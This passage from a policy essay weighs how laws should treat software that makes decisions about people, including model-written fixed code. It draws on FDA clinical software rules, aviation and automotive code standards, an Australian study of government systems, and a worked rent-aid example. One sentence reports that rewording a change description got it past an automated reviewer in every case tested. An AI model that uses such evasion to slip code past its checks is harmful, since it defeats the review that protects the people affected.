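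The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, suggests that the boundary of AI may not matter much in practice, because the AI Act's main duties apply only to a few categories, such as prohibited and high-risk systems. The technology behind those uses will often be sophisticated enough to count clearly as AI, and for other uses, whether a system counts as AI makes little practical difference.

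Linklaters is right about most software, but the Act imposes few or no duties for such software anyway, so an exemption would bring no benefit. A large language model that ranks job applicants is AI under any reading of the Act.

But high-risk decisions do not always need sophisticated technology. Data Protection Report disagrees with Linklaters, saying the definition "really matters", and gives the example of credit and insurance, where companies commonly use regression. If regression is not AI, the Act will impose no duties for many systems that would otherwise have fallen under the high-risk rules. Data Protection Report also advises companies with a high-risk use to check whether their tool might fall outside the definition. Breaking the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, so companies have good reason to follow that advice, and those with the simplest programs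 have the best chance of avoiding the rules.

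## Exemptions that require review and rules that look at use instead

Lawmakers can choose a rule between full AI duties and a blanket exemption for fixed code. The closest working example is in American medicine, where some software has been exempt since 2016 provided that a professional can check the basis for its advice.

### Medical software that a clinician can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, which can mean that a company needs clearance before selling it. In 2016 Congress removed some clinical decision support software, which advises on a patient's care, from the legal definition of a device. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, software must meet four criteria to qualify:

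1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single lab result or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

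The requirement for independent review comes closest to auditability, but FDA does not ask for the source code. Its nonbinding guidance recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should also explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, what data they used, and what clinical studies found. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag missing or unexpected values. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and even if it is proprietary.

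Two of FDA's examples, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes, show that a program's exemption can depend on the evidence it gives doctors. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression, and they could run on almost identical code. The cancer program is exempt because doctors get the full study reports and can see which studies best match the patient. The depression program provides neither, so it is a device.

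The rent-aid program would fail this standard, although anyone can read its four lines. A caseworker can see the eight-point penalty, but the city has no study, data or guideline that supports it. The program also grants or refuses aid outright rather than only recommending a decision.

A program's technique does not determine whether it is exempt. The FDA mentions machine learning alongside expert panels and statistical modelling as approaches a developer might describe. An app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from food, blood sugar and planned exercise is a device, even if it uses only simple arithmetic, because a patient uses it and the decision is urgent.

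The review criterion would still be hard for an opaque model to meet. FDA gives the example of an algorithm, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It remains a device, partly because doctors cannot see which variables influenced its advice. The law firm Covington points out that FDA has not directly addressed how AI products could meet the criteria.

### Time pressure and automation bias

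People tend to rely too heavily on suggestions from automated systems, a tendency researchers call automation bias. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the software did not flag it. FDA considers this more likely when a decision is urgent, because the doctor has little time to consider anything else. It therefore treats software for time-critical decisions as failing the review criterion. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's general risk of heart trouble, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains regulated.

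The law firm Covington says FDA has not defined "time-critical". Another law firm, Cooley, objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that FDA supports its concern with a single aeronautics article from 2004. Both firms advise companies that FDA regulates.

A more basic weakness is that the criterion depends on what the developer intends to make possible. A developer does not lose the exemption just because a doctor accepts every recommendation within two seconds. FDA suggests that some developers may need usability tests, but it does not ask them to track how often doctors check or reject the software's advice. Exempt software is also free from the reporting duties that apply to devices, so regulators are less likely to learn of any harm. Congress did keep one safeguard, which lets the health secretary bring a program back under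 regulation after finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

A caseworker who handles 60 applications in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which is enough to recalculate a rent-aid score but not to investigate whether the formula should consider eviction hearings. Someone needs to review the rule itself before the city uses it, when there is more time.

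### Generated code in aircraft and cars

Aircraft makers review software before it flies. Most follow DO-178C, a standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts as one way to show that software meets its safety rules. The standard sets objectives for each level of software, and the level depends on how much harm a failure could cause. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) advises applicants to satisfy all the objectives for their level and does not reduce them for code that is easy to read.

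Engineers were generating code automatically long before language models could write it. They might draw a diagram of a control system, for example, and have a tool turn it into a program. DO-178C and its companion standard, DO-330, allow two ways of dealing with such code:

- **Verify the output.** Developers check the generated code against all the objectives that apply to it. Pothon, who writes on these standards, explains that the generator then needs no qualification. Developers can combine reviews, analyses and automated checks.
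- **Qualify the generator.** Developers can skip some checks on the code if they have shown that the tool itself is reliable enough. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* describes the rules for tools as an adaptation of the rules for aircraft software. At the strictest level, testing a tool is nearly as demanding as testing the most critical flight software, according to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools.

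Conventional generators need this scrutiny because they also make mistakes. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) lists bug reports about Copilot, a conventional generator unrelated to the AI assistant of the same name. One report describes generated code that read beyond the memory set aside for it, and another describes code that would not compile.

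The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, is similar. How much qualification a tool needs depends on whether it could introduce or miss an error that affects safety, and on how likely later checks are to catch that error. A tool needs little or no qualification if later checks are very likely to catch its mistakes.

### Whether a language model could qualify

To qualify a generator, its maker must define what the tool should produce and show that it produces it. A compiler has such a definition because the rules of the programming language fix what each instruction means. Nobody can define the correct output for "rank applicants for emergency rent aid", because the request leaves so much unspecified, and making the model deterministic would not change that.

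Qualifying a language model is also difficult because the software that trained it and prepared its data might need qualification too. The industry forum FAS advises that, at four of the five levels of tool qualification, the tools used to build a qualified tool also need qualification unless someone verifies their output. A new version of the model would also need a new assessment.

Qt's *AI in Your Workflow. Not in the Analysis* states that current generative models cannot meet the requirements for tool qualification. Qt sells an analysis tool that contains no AI, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the difficulty of defining correct output for these models supports it. A model that only translated formal specifications into code would have a better chance of qualifying, because the specification would define the correct output. Even then, verifying each translation would probably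 be easier than qualifying the model.

That leaves verifying the output. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that writes code for the car-parts company AUMOVIO. Developers there review every change and trace it to a written requirement. One requirement, for example, is that engine speed must stay between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute, and the code rejects any value outside that range. A reviewer can trace the 800 to that requirement, but the eight-point penalty has no such source.

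The assistant includes a checking tool that developers can run on any code at any time. Zinovyeva and colleagues made it separate because they think a model is badly placed to judge whether code it wrote needs scrutiny. Nine developers who tried the assistant for two weeks reported using the checker more than any other feature, including on code they had written themselves.

The checker's results also show why it is risky to treat a good score as proof of quality. The checker matches patterns in the text and cannot trace how data move through a program. Model-written C code scored better than the engineers' own production code, but the researchers attribute this to how the checker scores code, not to better code. They also cite work by Mitropoulos and colleagues in which an attacker who kept rewording the description of a change got it past an automated reviewer in every case tested.

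The aviation and car standards do not exempt model-written code. Developers may use it if they check it as carefully as a colleague's work. This approach would stop the city from launching the rent-aid program without requirements, but it could not ensure that the requirements were fair or lawful, and Robodebt's averaging rule, for instance, would have passed such a check.

### Rules that look at the decision

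A law can also apply to any system that helps make an important decision about a person, regardless of how the software works. Canada's federal government does this in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and Colorado's 2026 statute takes a similar approach.

The best evidence for such a rule comes from Australia. Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?*, examined 163 automated systems that the state government of New South Wales was using or developing. They rated each one for risk under the state's own framework, and separately for whether it would count as AI under the European definition. They could rate 113 systems on both questions:

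| | AI under the European definition | Not AI |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially elevated risk | 20 | 29 |
| No elevated risk | 30 | 34 |

A rule limited to AI would miss 29 of the 49 riskier systems, including a partly automated decision tree for classifying prison inmates and a tool for managing defendants in a drug court. AI status was almost no guide to risk in this sample, since 41% of the riskier systems counted as AI, compared with 47% of the others.

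These figures are approximate because one researcher made the ratings, mostly from short descriptions. A second person rated the risk of 34 systems and agreed on 18. Only four of the 16 disagreements were direct contradictions; in the rest, at least one rater answered "could not tell". The researchers also classed systems described as decision trees as rule-based, though some might count as AI if an algorithm had learned them from data. The ratings measure potential risk, so they do not show that any of these systems harmed anyone.

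Rules that apply according to a system's use also have practical advantages. An agency cannot escape its duties by rewriting a model as code, and a regulator does not have to find out who or what wrote the code. Bello y Villarino and colleagues add that a software update can introduce AI into a simple system without its users noticing. They also warn that rules that cover only AI can encourage agencies to keep old rule-based systems when newer ones would produce better results.

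The main drawback is that duties apply to more systems. In the Australian sample, a rule for all riskier systems would cover 49 instead of 20. Some of the extra systems are simple, such as one that pays motorists a rebate by checking their toll spending against a set of eligibility rules. The main evaluator rated it potentially risky because it directly affects many people's money, but the second evaluator did not. A full risk assessment might be excessive for such a program, but a short test of its eligibility rules would not be. A law can therefore cover trivial software without an unreasonable burden if the duties grow with the possible harm. It can also add duties for opaque systems, whose behaviour is harder to predict.

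Regulators would still disagree about which uses are risky. When the researchers applied the European and Australian risk tests to 104 systems, the results differed for 28. A system's use can also change after launch. Horizon began as accounting software for post offices, which few people would have listed as a high-risk use, and the Post Office later used its figures to prosecute people.

### Limited controllability

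Rules could also draw the line at "limited controllability", which Meinel and colleagues consider a more workable sign of AI than technical complexity. In plain terms, this means that people cannot reliably predict, steer or correct what a system does.

The table compares the three approaches. Its last column uses that ordinary meaning, so a court or regulator with a more precise test might reach different answers.

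| System | European definition of AI | Scope by use | Limited controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent-aid program | Unclear | Covered | Probably not covered, because an official can read and change every line |
| Robodebt's averaging rule | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered, because the department could have changed it at any time |
| Horizon | Not covered | Probably not covered at launch | Probably covered, because its own developers struggled to correct it |
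| Neural network written out as constants | Covered if it learned from data | Covered if it helps decide about people | Covered |
| Bakery's model-written stock list | Unclear | Not covered | Probably not covered |

A controllability test has the advantage of covering large programs that nobody can follow, even those written entirely by people, as well as neural networks disguised as code. But it offers little protection against a short, harmful rule, which is the kind of program an exemption for fixed code is most likely to let through.

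The result also depends on whose control the test measures. The city can change the rent-aid formula in seconds, a caseworker may have to follow it, and a tenant can only appeal. If the test measures only the owner's control, it will exempt almost any small program, however little control other people have.

### A conditional exemption

Suppose a law covers the rent-aid program because of its use, but the legislature wants to spare short, readable programs some of the duties. It could offer an exemption with seven conditions:

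| Condition | Objection it meets | Main cost | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit: one person can read everything that affects the decision in an hour | Reviewers cannot keep up with generated code | Programs for complicated benefits rules do not qualify | A developer moves the rules into a data table that nobody counts |
| Written specification, finished before the code | Reviewers have no standard to judge the code against | Officials have to settle disputed questions of policy | A model derives the specification from the finished code |
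| Named reviewer who did not request the code and can block it | People could read the code, but nobody has | Staff time, and small offices may lack anyone suitable | The reviewer signs without reading |
| Record of every choice the model made | A model's judgments become policy unnoticed | A few hours for a short program | A model writes a plausible reason for each choice |
| Tests for protected attributes and proxies | Code can disadvantage a group without naming it | The city needs data about applicants' sex, race and so on | The city tests only for direct use of these attributes |
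| Fixed version with a published fingerprint | The published code may not be the code in use | Very little | The cut-off sits in a settings file that the fingerprint leaves out |
| New review after every change | A review applies only to the version reviewed | Frequent rewriting becomes expensive | The city calls each change minor |

The rent-aid program easily meets the size limit. The specification takes more work, because the city has to decide what the fund is for. It might write:

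```
Purpose: keep households from losing their homes.

1. A household with no arrears gets no aid.
2. A household with an eviction hearing within 30 days comes first.
3. More arrears or more dependants never lowers a household's priority.
4. Employment history does not count.
5. If a field is blank, a caseworker decides.
```

The rent-aid program meets only the third requirement. It gives aid to a household with seven dependants and no arrears, ignores eviction hearings, penalises employment gaps and has no rule for blank fields.

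The specification still contains no reason for making a month of arrears worth ten points or setting the cut-off at 35. These numbers belong in the record of the model's choices, along with what the model left out, such as a pending eviction. For each choice, the reviewer would have to find a source outside the model, such as a law, data on past applicants or a decision by a responsible official. If no source exists, an official must make the choice or the city must remove that part of the formula. The city might base the cut-off on the fund's budget, working down the ranking until the money runs out.

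Choosing the reviewer is harder in a small office, where the official who asked for the program may be the only one who understands it. The city could borrow a reviewer from another department or share one with neighbouring cities. A regulator could test whether reviewers read the programs by occasionally sending them one with a known fault and recording whether they reject it.

Testing for direct use of sex or race takes minutes, but testing for proxies requires a large enough group of applicants. In the earlier example of 100 women and 100 men, the employment penalty reduced the women's success rate to 78% of the men's. Without the penalty, all of them would score 35 points and receive aid. With only 20 women and 20 men and the same rates, 14 women and 18 men would succeed, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A small fund may have to combine its data with other cities' to get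 a useful result.

The fingerprint should cover the settings and data tables as well as the code, so that nobody can change the cut-off without changing the fingerprint. After any change, the city would give the reviewer a list of the possible applications whose results differ between the old and new versions. That makes it difficult to describe a change as minor when it alters who gets aid. The exemption should also expire after a set period, perhaps a year, even if the code stays the same. Otherwise the database could start recording arrears in weeks instead of months without anyone noticing.

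If all this took 40 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, it would cost $4,000. Trooskens and colleagues' estimates imply that fixed code saves about two cents per decision compared with calling a model, so the city would need to process nearly 190,000 applications to recover that cost from savings on model fees alone. The code might still save caseworkers' time, and the city would have to meet the full duties if it used an opaque model, which could cost more. But the conditions would make the exemption most attractive for programs that handle many cases and rarely change.

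Stricter conditions should reduce the harm from each exempt program, but fewer organisations would give up opaque models to qualify, so the effect on total harm is uncertain. None of the seven conditions requires measuring how often the program refuses households that need help. A legislature would have to add that requirement or keep the duties on accuracy, monitoring and appeals.

Someone must also check that organisations meet the conditions, since New York's employers could decide for themselves whether the hiring law applied to them. The city could file its specification, record of choices, test results and fingerprint in a public register before launch, much as the FAA asks aircraft companies to submit records of how they developed their software. A regulator could then audit a random sample of registered programs, including ones nobody has complained about, and withdraw the exemption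 from any that fail.
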